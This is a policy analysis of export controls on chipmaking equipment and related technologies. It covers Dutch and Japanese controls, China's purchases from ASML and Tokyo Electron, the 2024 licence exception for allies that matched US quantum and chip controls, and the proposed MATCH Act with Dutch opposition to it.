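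The allies' export control systems are narrow because governments built them around international agreements on weapons. The most relevant of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lists dual-use goods. Adding an item requires consensus among its members, which include Russia, and can take up to three years. The Netherlands and Japan instead used national powers they already had. The Dutch used Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which allows a member state to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used Article 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a statute it also uses to screen foreign investment. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the allies' delay.

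The gap in the other three rows is also partly a matter of choice. BIS restricted the work of American engineers by using a power meant for weapons of mass destruction, with the new argument that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" support for such weapons. The allies do not read their own laws that way, and would probably need new legislation or a similarly bold interpretation to match the American rule.

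Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, listed the consequences in Senate testimony in February 2023: the allies would not restrict what their citizens did to help advanced Chinese factories, copy the Entity List, or have special controls on supplies to Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse licenses for advanced chip sales to China, but Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would apply no such presumption to its new list.

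A control on listed goods can also fail when production moves abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad.

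### Rules that do not name China

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese control list mentions China. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister in 2023, called her country's export control policy "country-neutral" and said officials judged each application on the product, its use, the buyer and the destination. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said his government did not have "one particular country in mind". This wording follows the practice of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding document rules out controls aimed at any state or group of states.

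A company needs a licence to export a listed machine, whatever the destination, and officials decide which destinations concern them. Ministers can therefore treat Chinese buyers more strictly or more leniently without rewriting the rule. The rule is also hard to assess, because the list is country-neutral and doesn't show how many Chinese applications succeed.

Allen and Goldston found that the Dutch have no controls on named buyers, while the House Select Committee on the CCP reports that both allies have restricted some sales of specified tools according to the buyer. Both can be right, because a Dutch official can refuse to allow the sale of a listed machine to a particular factory without any public blacklist. The official cannot do this for an unlisted machine unless one of the weapons-related rules applies.

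### Repairing machines already in China

Toolmakers station engineers at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and keep production going. American firms need a licence to do this at advanced Chinese factories. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron do not need one, even to service machines that their governments would no longer let them sell there.

Allen and Goldston, however, mention an allegation that the Netherlands declined to renew ASML's licence to service its systems in China and supply spare parts. Both accounts could be true if the refusal covered only some machines or parts, but the Dutch government does not publish its licensing decisions. In 2023 and 2024, ASML also applied for American licences to send items to its own repair subsidiaries in China and to two Chinese chipmakers linked to Huawei. The House Select Committee on the CCP found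 that BIS had approved none of the applications the committee examined. ASML could still ship most items from the Netherlands, where it does not usually need American permission.

A ban on servicing might do more damage than a ban on new sales, because it would affect machines China has already bought. Some experts think those machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, since the toolmakers' engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could do the same work for another employer. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, although Beijing RSLaser might provide light sources for lithography machines, and unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry. A ban would matter less for Tokyo Electron's machines, because Chinese companies already make etching and deposition tools close to what advanced factories need. Dutch servicing is the more important gap, because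 Chinese companies have no comparable substitute for ASML's machines.

### What the toolmakers sold to China

China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, up 66% from about $23 billion in 2022. Castellano gives lower totals for equipment sales: $17.8 billion in 2021, $29.2 billion in 2024 and $26.8 billion in 2025. The committee's $38 billion includes services, which probably explains part of the difference. By both counts, sales grew after the controls began.

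The approximate dollar figures for 2024 in the table below combine each company's China share with its reported revenue.

| Home country | Toolmakers | China's share of sales, 2024 | Sales to China, 2024 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied, Lam, KLA | 36–42% | about $20 billion | nearly $19 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Netherlands | ASML | 36% | about $12 billion | 29% of sales in 2025; about 20% expected in 2026 |
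| Japan | Tokyo Electron | 44% | about $6 billion | about 35% of sales expected in the year to March 2026 |

Customs figures for direct US shipments understate how much chipmaking equipment American firms sell to China. China recorded only about $2 billion of equipment shipped from the United States in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but American firms also supply China from factories in Singapore and Malaysia. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that imports from those two countries rose to record highs.

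Chinese buyers adapted to the Dutch restrictions by buying more of ASML's older immersion machines. China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero once the restrictions applied, while orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP notes that the 1980i can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently.

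The controls probably account for some of the growth, because Chinese factories bought machines before the exporting countries could ban their sale. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they absorbed the machines they already had. But some toolmakers told the committee that the growth came from shipping backlogged Chinese orders after customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023. Sales have since fallen. The top five Japanese toolmakers' combined sales to China dropped 10% in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026).

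### How much of an American cut survives?

The House committee's data on sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restriction list at the time allow a rough estimate of how much allied firms sold in place of American ones.

In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold these companies $786 million of equipment, 56% less than in 2022. Sales in 2022 were therefore about $1.79 billion (786 ÷ 0.44), and they fell by about $1 billion over the two years.

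ASML sold the restricted companies $2.98 billion worth of tools in 2024, and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. Their combined sales to these companies were more than three times the 2022 total, an increase of at least $2.8 billion. On these totals, the increase fully offset the American cut.

But ASML's sales mostly did not replace American tools, because a lithography machine cannot do the job of an etching tool. Tokyo Electron's sales could have replaced them. If its sales to these companies also tripled, they rose by about $0.82 billion, and the result depends on how much of that increase replaced American machines.

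| Share of Tokyo Electron's increase that replaced American tools | American sales replaced | Share of the $1 billion cut that survives |
|---|---|---|
| All | $0.82 billion | 18% |
| Half | $0.41 billion | 59% |
| None | $0 | 100% |

The top row is too pessimistic. Tokyo Electron also sells machines that coat wafers before lithography and develop them afterwards, and demand for those would have grown with ASML's sales. The restriction lists also grew. When the United States listed YMTC, a big memory chipmaker, in December 2022, Tokyo Electron's existing sales to YMTC began to count as restricted. The listing also hides part of the American cut, because the 2022 figure leaves out earlier American sales to YMTC. A result nearer the middle row seems more likely, in which Japan alone undid a large part of the cut but not all of it.

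If Japan adopts the American controls and the Netherlands does not, the restrictions on etching and deposition tools remain almost as effective, because ASML does not make those tools. But Chinese factories can still buy ASML's lithography machines, which they cannot get anywhere else. A Dutch refusal would therefore barely change an estimate of lost American sales, but it could help Chinese chip production more than a Japanese refusal would.

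Buyers can get round an American ban without turning to allied firms. Between 2023 and 2024 Lam's sales to companies already on a restriction list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the United States listed later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that the second group was buying in place of the first, and therefore wants controls on machines to cover all of China instead of only named buyers.

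### The toolmakers' case against further controls

ASML argues that tighter limits would help China replace it. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act, a US bill to make the allies match American controls, would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

CSIS answers that China set targets in 2015, three years before the modern controls began, to make its own immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, which the United States never controlled. Some evidence in the same study supports ASML, however. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to YMTC, the company put more than 800 people to work on replacing American suppliers because it feared future controls. CSIS concludes that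 the controls made China more eager to replace foreign tools, but does not find that they sped up its progress.

That study dates from 2024, and Chinese toolmakers have grown since. Castellano puts their world market share at 6.5% in 2025, up from 1.2% in 2021. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers now account for more than 30% of equipment in China. These figures are consistent with ASML's warning, but subsidies and a boom in factory building would also have produced growth. The companies' warnings of commercial harm are less convincing. In November 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out of growth, customers would build the factories elsewhere, with little effect on ASML's outlook for 2030.

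### Retaliation and Chinese chip output

Before China took much action against the Netherlands, its ambassador there, Tan Jian, warned that "China won't just swallow this". In July 2023, as the Dutch and Japanese rules were coming in, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. It also protested against proposed additions to Japan's controls in January 2025, so writing the rules without naming a country has not spared the allies much criticism. The costliest retaliation against the Netherlands came later and was over Nexperia, not ASML.

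The controls seem to have limited China's output of advanced chips. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by 2023 without EUV machines, but China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown little since then, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The US government estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. Another estimate was that Huawei could make as many as 800,000 that year with the help of stockpiled components, but that output would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. American companies were expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. The higher Huawei estimate is under 6% of that, and many of the American chips were two to four times as powerful.

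The tool controls were only one of the limits on China's AI chip production. China was also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, which the United States restricted separately in December 2024. China's market share has kept growing in older types of chip, for which the three governments left most equipment uncontrolled.

### The tool controls against the four tests

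The controls cover the most advanced machines well but the rest poorly. China has bought no EUV machines from ASML, and it stopped ordering the immersion models the Dutch restricted in 2023. The main gaps are older tools, sales to restricted Chinese buyers, and repairs. Dutch and Japanese companies can still give a Chinese factory blacklisted by BIS much equipment and help that American companies may not provide.

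The delay between American and allied controls has shortened. Japan followed the October 2022 controls after nine months and the Netherlands after eleven, and the Dutch took another eleven months to list the two older immersion machines. The Dutch additions of April 2025 came only four months after the American rules of December 2024. But buyers stockpiled whenever they expected a new rule, so even a short delay weakened the controls.

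Enforcement is harder to judge, and US enforcement has weaknesses too. BIS approved more than half of the licences that two toolmakers requested for SMIC. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). If Lutnick was right, the strictest control had failed, but there is no public proof.

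The allied rules have lasted well so far. The Dutch coalition that took office in July 2024 tightened the controls it inherited, and neither ally repealed its list when American policy stalled. The allies have been less willing to accept new American demands. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November 2026 on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk. The government still kept its own controls on ASML's most advanced machines at the time.

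## Matching export lists and licence-free trade since 2024

After pressing the Netherlands and Japan to control chipmaking tools, the United States took a gentler approach to other technologies in 2024, mainly quantum computers and the newest chip designs. If an ally put the same items on its own export control list at the same thresholds, American suppliers could ship them there without a licence. By December 2024, 14 countries qualified for at least some items.

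### From COCOM to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which met in Paris from 1950. Its members agreed which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. Most exceptions needed everyone's consent, so one government could block another's sale. COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose founding members included Russia, replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar members still agree on shared control lists, but each government decides which exports to license, and none can veto another's sales.

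New entries on the list still need consensus, which Allen and Goldston consider unfeasible on anything with geopolitical implications while Russia is a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most other members tried to deny it the kinds of goods the lists cover, so it had little reason to help improve the lists. Members still agreed changes in December 2023, but most were technical, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The changes did not include new controls on quantum computers.

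Willing governments therefore negotiated the controls among themselves, and each put them into national law. Allen and Goldston call this informal approach "Wassenaar minus one". A single set of British regulations carried out the changes agreed at Wassenaar and added controls that Britain and "like-minded countries" had committed to separately.

### The same numbers in several laws

In the earlier cases, allies matched rules the United States had already adopted. This time some allies adopted the controls before it did. Britain's took effect in April 2024. Canada's first five, set out in Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters No. 1129* (2024), applied from 20 July. BIS published its version on 5 September, describing it as the product of "extensive discussions with international partners". The order of adoption is therefore weak evidence of who proposed the controls.

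Governments worry about quantum computers because a sufficiently powerful one could break most of the encryption that protects communications and bank transactions. The lists also cover the equipment needed to build one. The table compares the American controls with Britain's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* and Canada's two batches of controls. The second Canadian batch appeared as a proposal in December 2024, in the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024).

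| Item | United States, September 2024 | Britain, April 2024 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | From 34 physical qubits, with limits on error | From 34 physical qubits, with limits on error | From 34 physical qubits, with "a small margin of error" |
| Control chips that work in extreme cold | Designed for 4.5 kelvin or below | Same | Same |
| Amplifiers that read out qubits | Below 1 kelvin, 2–15 GHz, noise under 0.015 decibels | Same | Same, proposed December 2024 |
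| Cooling systems | At least 600 microwatts at 0.1 kelvin or below, for over 48 hours | Same | Over 600 microwatts at 0.1 kelvin or below, proposed December 2024 |
| AI chips | Separate, older entry from a performance score of 4,800 | Score of 6,000 and data transfer of 600 gigabytes a second | In neither batch |

Two governments would not independently choose a noise limit as specific as 0.015 decibels. Canada says it developed its thresholds with allies to reach a common understanding of "where the threshold of concern lies".

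The quantum entry combines two measurements, the number of physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) that work together and how often an operation on a pair of them goes wrong. Under the British entry, a machine with 150 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is 0.1% or lower, but one with 1,000 qubits needs a licence at 0.5% or lower. A machine with 2,000 qubits needs one whatever its error rate. BIS (2024) explains that the error threshold rises with the number of qubits because larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct them.

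Britain and the United States set different performance thresholds for controlling AI chips. Both score a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 4,992, which is above the American threshold and below the British one. Britain also limits its controls to chips with fast links to other chips. BIS had the same condition in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by making the H800 for China, with slower links. BIS dropped the condition a year later, but Britain wrote it into law six months after that. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on H800s, which the British entry would not have covered. These differences matter less in practice because American controls apply to Nvidia's chips wherever they are made.

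### How the licence exception works

In its September rule, BIS required a licence to export the new items to every country, including allies such as Britain. It also created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries with equivalent controls.

Suppose an American company wants to sell a cooling system for quantum computers to a university laboratory abroad.

1. The company checks the machine against the thresholds. If it provides 600 microwatts of cooling at 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours, it needs a licence for every destination unless an exception applies.
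2. It looks up that item in a table on BIS's website, because countries qualify item by item. In December 2024 Finland and Germany qualified for cooling systems. Japan did not, although it qualified for quantum computers themselves.
3. If the destination qualifies, the company can ship without applying. The Finnish laboratory could later send the machine to a British one on the same terms.
4. If the destination does not qualify, the company usually has to apply, because BIS closed most of its other exceptions for these items. Officials presume they will approve sales to a group consisting mostly of Wassenaar members, including Japan and South Korea. They presume they will refuse sales to China and Russia, and judge the rest case by case.

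So the reward is fairly small. A Japanese laboratory would probably get the cooling system anyway, after some delay and paperwork. BIS expected the whole rule to generate about 800 extra submissions.

A country qualifies when BIS decides that its technical parameters "substantially align" with the American ones. The table changed quickly between BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) and the December 2024 version.

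| | 5 September 2024 | 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries qualifying for anything, besides the US | 8 | 14 |
| Countries qualifying for every item | Britain, Italy | Britain, Italy, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands |
| Quantum computers | 7 countries | 14 |
| Cooling systems | 3 countries | 6 |
| Metal 3D printers | 2 countries | 5 |

Japan, Denmark and Finland gained entries on 17 September, Norway in November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia in December. Many countries control finished quantum computers, but fewer control the parts. Even so, the six that control cooling systems include Finland, home of Bluefors, the best-known manufacturer, and Britain, where Oxford Nanoscience makes them.

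BIS may have checked the details loosely. From September its table listed Canada as controlling the low-noise amplifiers, which Canada did not propose to control until December. The Canadian entry could be a mistake, since the December table also lists France twice for one item. The regulation also lagged behind the table. In April 2025 the official text of the exception, BIS's *Implemented Export Control (IEC)* (2024), still relied on the table of 17 September 2024, which did not include the Netherlands, so an American exporter using the later Dutch entry would have had reason to seek legal advice.

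BIS also gave some of the benefit to places that had not matched the list. The newest chips use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the current-carrying channel on every side. American companies already working on these transistors with partners in South Korea or Taiwan received a general licence to continue, provided they reported to BIS every year. Neither place was in the table, but both have chipmakers that American firms could not easily replace.

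The exception does not help with investment either. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2024) points out that the new worldwide controls can make a CFIUS filing compulsory even for an investor from a qualifying country. An ally would need the separate status of excepted foreign state for relief from that requirement.

Other countries can get licence-free access by a different route. In July 2026 the Commerce Department opened a path for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government to obtain a wide range of sensitive technology, including AI chips, without a licence, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026). The UAE had not qualified for any item in the 2024 table.

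### Which allies escaped the December 2024 rule

In December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines and exempted 33 countries from some licence requirements, but South Korea was not one of them. Allen and Goldston present the exemption as an incentive for South Korea, which might receive one later if it adopts equivalent controls. Until then, the rule can restrict Korean chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory even when they ship from Korea.

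The rule's product codes include dry-etching machines, according to Torres Trade Law's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access to Semiconductor Technology*, and certain advanced ones are also on the IEC list. Matching the American list for these machines therefore spared Korean laboratories the wait for a licence, but failing to match it could do much more harm, because Korean toolmakers could lose their Chinese customers.

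However, matching does not fully explain the 33 exemptions. All 14 countries in the December IEC table are on BIS's exemption list, but so are 19 others, including Poland, Hungary and Switzerland. Hungary got the same exemption as the Netherlands without adopting the Dutch controls. The list covers every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. BIS may have reasoned that most of these countries had few machines to sell, or that it made little sense to divide a single market.

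BIS can also take such privileges away. Its November rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime" among the possible consequences for governments that tolerate evasion.

### What EU law adds and obstructs

When an EU member controls extra items under Article 9 of the dual-use regulation, as the Dutch did with lithography machines, the Commission publishes the national list, and Article 10 lets other members require licences for items on it. If Finland controls a cooling system, for example, officials in a member state that does not control it can tell an exporter that a particular sale raises a public security concern and needs a licence. Members can therefore use each other's technical work, but only when officials notice the sale.

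Most dual-use goods also move between EU member states without a licence. A company that would be refused a licence to export directly from one member state has a reason to ship from another, so it matters what the shortest national list covers.

Members' laws still differ on basic points. The regulation allows each government to require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter merely suspects a weapons-related use. By May 2026, 15 members had adopted such a rule, 11 had not, and Belgium had done so in part (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The Netherlands, Germany, France and Spain were among the 11, although all four were in BIS's table for quantum computers.

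Reform has narrowed the differences in which items EU members control. The Commission normally adds goods to the common list once members have accepted them in an international regime, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar could also hold up EU law. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed uniform EU controls on items blocked in this way. An update that took effect in November 2025 added quantum computers and several kinds of chipmaking equipment to the common list. The update extended these controls to all 27 members, whereas a year earlier BIS had recognised only eight of them for such controls. Each government still decides its own licence applications.

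### Did the reward work better than pressure?

The texts and dates suggest that it did. Allies adopted the same obscure measurements, some of them before the United States, and 14 had qualifying controls within three months of the American rule. By contrast, Japan and the Netherlands took most of a year to follow the American tool controls of 2022.

But the exception cannot have been the main reason, because Britain and Canada legislated before it existed. Their negotiators may have known it was coming, yet neither government gave it as a reason. The Canada Gazette analysis explains that matching controls would stop exporters elsewhere from using Canada as a transit point to get round their own laws. The table's growth from 8 countries to 14 is also weak evidence of the exception's influence, because the table records when BIS recognised a control rather than when a country adopted it. Canada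 counted Finland as having adopted controls by May 2024, but Finland entered the table only in September.

The controls also cost companies little. Canada asked 13 organisations for comments on its second batch, and the four that replied expected no effect on their current business. It forecast fewer than 100 permit applications a year and an administrative cost to businesses of $150 a year. Exports to the United States, the main partner of Canada's quantum industry, do not need these permits. Britain's Department for Business and Trade expected a noticeable effect on only a small number of companies, mostly in the quantum sector. The United States had used pressure when allied companies such as ASML stood to lose billions, but it offered a reward for adopting controls that put little of their business at risk. The smoother result in 2024 may therefore be due more to the lower stakes than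 to the reward.

Advanced dry-etching machines come closest to a fair comparison, because the United States used both methods on them. All 14 countries had qualifying controls by December 2024. Japan, the one with the most etching business to lose, had already added etching tools to its export control list in 2023 after American pressure, so it was rewarded for something it had already done.

Enforcement is a larger weakness, because BIS compares the technical parameters of countries' controls, not their licensing decisions. American officials apply a presumption of denial to applications to export these items to China. Canadian officials review each application individually and refuse it when the export would harm Canada's foreign or defence policy or fail other legal criteria. The two countries could therefore reach opposite decisions on exports to the same Chinese buyer without Canada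 losing its place in the table.

The thresholds will also need to change. BIS chose 34 qubits with the "near-term generation" of machines in mind, and members of Canada's quantum industry warned that the technology was advancing too quickly to predict. COCOM's members could revise their list in a single forum, but the governments that agreed the 2024 controls would have to negotiate new numbers informally and then each amend its own law. Any country that was slow to do so would, for a time, still be selling what the others had stopped selling.

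## The MATCH Act: a US deadline for allied export controls

In 2024 the United States rewarded allies for matching its export lists. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would instead set them a deadline. Countries that build chipmaking machines would have about five months to block sales of the most important ones to China and to stop servicing many of those already there. US officials would then have to apply US law to the machines of any country that had not complied.

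### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is still a bill. Congress is negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defence policy bill, according to Stan (2026), *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by late July, according to Ioanes (2026), *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*, and the two chambers then have to agree on one text. Attaching the Act to the defence bill is attractive because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Those bills included FIRRMA and the federal ban on Huawei equipment in 2018, and the outbound investment statute in 2025. If the attempt fails, the MATCH Act lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

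Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill on 2 April. Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 13 April with three co-sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. A week later Baumgartner offered a milder text to replace the original House bill. Negotiations over the defence bill will decide which of the three texts, if any, becomes law.

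### Machines, companies and repairs

The original House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers chipmaking equipment that no "country of concern" makes both in high volume and to the market leader's standard. Those countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and others may be added. American officials decide which machines qualify, but they must include every immersion DUV lithography machine and certain etching and deposition tools, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics".

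That phrase would stop Chinese factories from buying the next model down, which they did when the Dutch restricted the machines with the most precise overlay. Dutch officials now judge each licence application separately, but they would have to refuse every sale to China except to existing foreign-owned factories there.

The comparison with Chinese products is fixed on the date the bill becomes law. If China learned to make a good immersion machine in 2029, ASML would still be barred from selling its own there, and would lose sales without denying China anything. Baumgartner's replacement text does not fix the comparison to that date, although it also contains a minimum list.

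The House bill's findings name fifteen Chinese companies. Five design or make chips (Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC), and ten make chipmaking equipment, including NAURA, AMEC and SMEE. The findings have no legal force, but the bill's binding definition of a "covered facility" includes any advanced chip factory in a country of concern and any plant that one of the five chip companies, or any Chinese toolmaker, owns or has ever owned. It also includes companies with a joint venture or research agreement with one of them.

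For these facilities, the ban covers far more than advanced machines. Allies would have to refuse them every "applicable item", meaning anything the United States has brought under its export rules or could bring under them. A product qualifies if it contains a chip "presumptively" made with American technology, so a Japanese manufacturer could not sell NAURA a vacuum pump with an ordinary control chip. This provision partly answers ASML's warning that controls speed up its Chinese competitors, since those competitors would lose foreign parts too.

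The definition of servicing is equally wide, covering installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Under the House and Senate bills, a toolmaker would need a licence for any of these at a covered facility, and officials would have to refuse it.

### From signature to American jurisdiction

Suppose the president signs the original House text on 18 December 2026, exactly one year after the outbound investment statute became law.

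1. American diplomats immediately ask each allied supplier country, such as the Netherlands or Japan, for two things: a ban on selling the listed machines anywhere in China, and a ban on supplying or servicing the covered facilities. By 16 February 2027 officials give Congress the lists of machines and facilities. By 18 March they tell it which allies have not agreed and what incentives might help.
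2. On 17 May, day 150, the Commerce and State Departments either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted both bans or list the countries that have not.
3. Officials may postpone that date once, by up to 90 days, to 15 August. The Defense and Energy Departments must agree, and an ally must be taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones.
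4. If officials cannot certify every country, they must issue regulations that apply American controls to exports from the countries on the list.
5. If a listed country later adopts the controls, officials may lift the American ones. If they find that it has since weakened its rules, they have 60 days to put them back.

The Dutch moved this fast in April 2025, but the allies took much longer to introduce their first controls, and none has yet adopted anything like the ban on named factories.

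In step four, officials can claim jurisdiction over the foreign machine itself, which extends the foreign direct product rule, or they can restrict what foreign manufacturers do with American components. For example, ASML makes light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. The United States could allow their export only on condition that the finished machine does not go to China, without claiming any authority over the machine. A European court would find it harder to object to this than to a claim over a Dutch product, although ASML might buy light sources from Japan's Gigaphoton instead.

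### How the three versions differ

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Replacement House text, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales of listed machines to China | Refuse | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Servicing at covered factories | Refuse | Refuse | Require a licence, with no presumption |
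| Chinese companies in the binding text | Huawei and Hua Hong; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC through an earlier law; all toolmakers | Same | None by name; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already restricted in January 2026; all toolmakers |
| Finding about allies | One for all countries | Separate for each country | One for all countries |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is as strict as the House bill but gives more room to diplomacy. Before extending American controls to a country, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomatic channels with it and that more delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to spare the Netherlands could delay that certification. The Senate bill is also fairer between allies. Under the House bill, if any one ally refuses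 to cooperate, the American servicing rule applies at every covered factory, so on a literal reading Dutch engineers could need American licences because of Japan's refusal.

The replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is gentler with allies and more protective of American toolmakers. Officials may not use the waiver in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Under another clause, nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match in practice. If the allies refused to match the controls and the extension of American law failed, American companies could cite that clause to argue against being restricted alone. The text also suggests ending the licence exemptions that allied suppliers such as the Netherlands and Japan now have.

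In late November, Europeans were still objecting to the stricter versions. Stan gives the deadline as 150 days, and the Dutch parliament complained about a ban on servicing. Neither describes the replacement text, under which servicing would need a licence that officials could grant.

### The supporters' case

All three texts start from the claim that AI is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power" and that the United States and its allies still lead in the machines behind it. The bill would make it harder for Chinese chipmakers to produce AI chips, according to Sterling and Alper's Reuters report, *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

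The best argument for the bill is that a ban on new sales only partly limits China's chipmaking as long as Dutch and Japanese engineers can service the machines it already has.

Supporters also want to be fair to American companies, whose sales to restricted Chinese buyers fell while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's rose. All three texts call for a "level global playing field". This commercial grievance also affects security, because companies that keep losing orders to allied competitors will lobby to loosen the American rules.

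The allies still have no equivalent of the Entity List or of the limits on what American engineers may do, and the remaining argument is that persuasion has therefore failed. But failed diplomacy only partly explains the gap. The allies did restrict the machines they were asked to restrict, and the American controls have changed little since December 2024, so there has been less for them to match. The Senate bill calls a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

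### Would the machines stop without foreign engineers?

ChinaTalk doubts that a servicing ban would stop the machines, since the toolmakers' Chinese engineers could go on maintaining them for another employer. That is probably right about hands-on work, because engineers who leave ASML's Chinese subsidiary keep their years of experience in calibrating machines. But it probably understates the effect of losing replacement optics, firmware updates and the specialists in Veldhoven who diagnose faults remotely, all of which the House and Senate bills would cut off.

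The one partial trial came in October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC. The company kept making memory chips and later brought out denser ones. But Dutch and Japanese engineers could still help it, so the episode is better evidence about losing one country's engineers than about losing everyone's.

The deadline would also give the factories time to stockpile, as they did in 2023, and spare parts are easier to stockpile than lithography machines. The drafters anticipated this, since officials who grant a waiver must tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling. A ban would more likely cause a gradual fall in output and quality than a sudden stop. The fall would be worst in lithography, where Chinese suppliers are weakest.

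### The Dutch case

The Dutch government began objecting within weeks of the bill's introduction. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in written answers that he had raised objections with Congress and the administration, particularly about the bill's extraterritorial reach, the South China Morning Post reported. In June he went to Washington to meet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. He called it "exceptional" for him to take his concerns to Congress in person, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026).

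In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said in New York that he was confident of finding a solution with the American government, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML* (2026). By late November that confidence had gone. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage in chips and therefore in AI. "We will not simply be told what to do," he said. If Congress passed the bill, the Dutch would ask the administration not to enforce it.

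On the same day, the Dutch parliament adopted a motion urging Congress not to pass the bill in its present form. Michiel Hoogeveen of the right-wing party JA21 proposed the motion, and members of parties from the Socialists to the Christian Democrats signed it. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026), the motion states that the Netherlands shares American concerns about sensitive chip technology and that its export policy is already very strict.

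Parliament's trade committee then wrote to Congress directly, which is unusual. In the letter, the committee accuses the bill's authors of replacing partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). It also argues that the United States would undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

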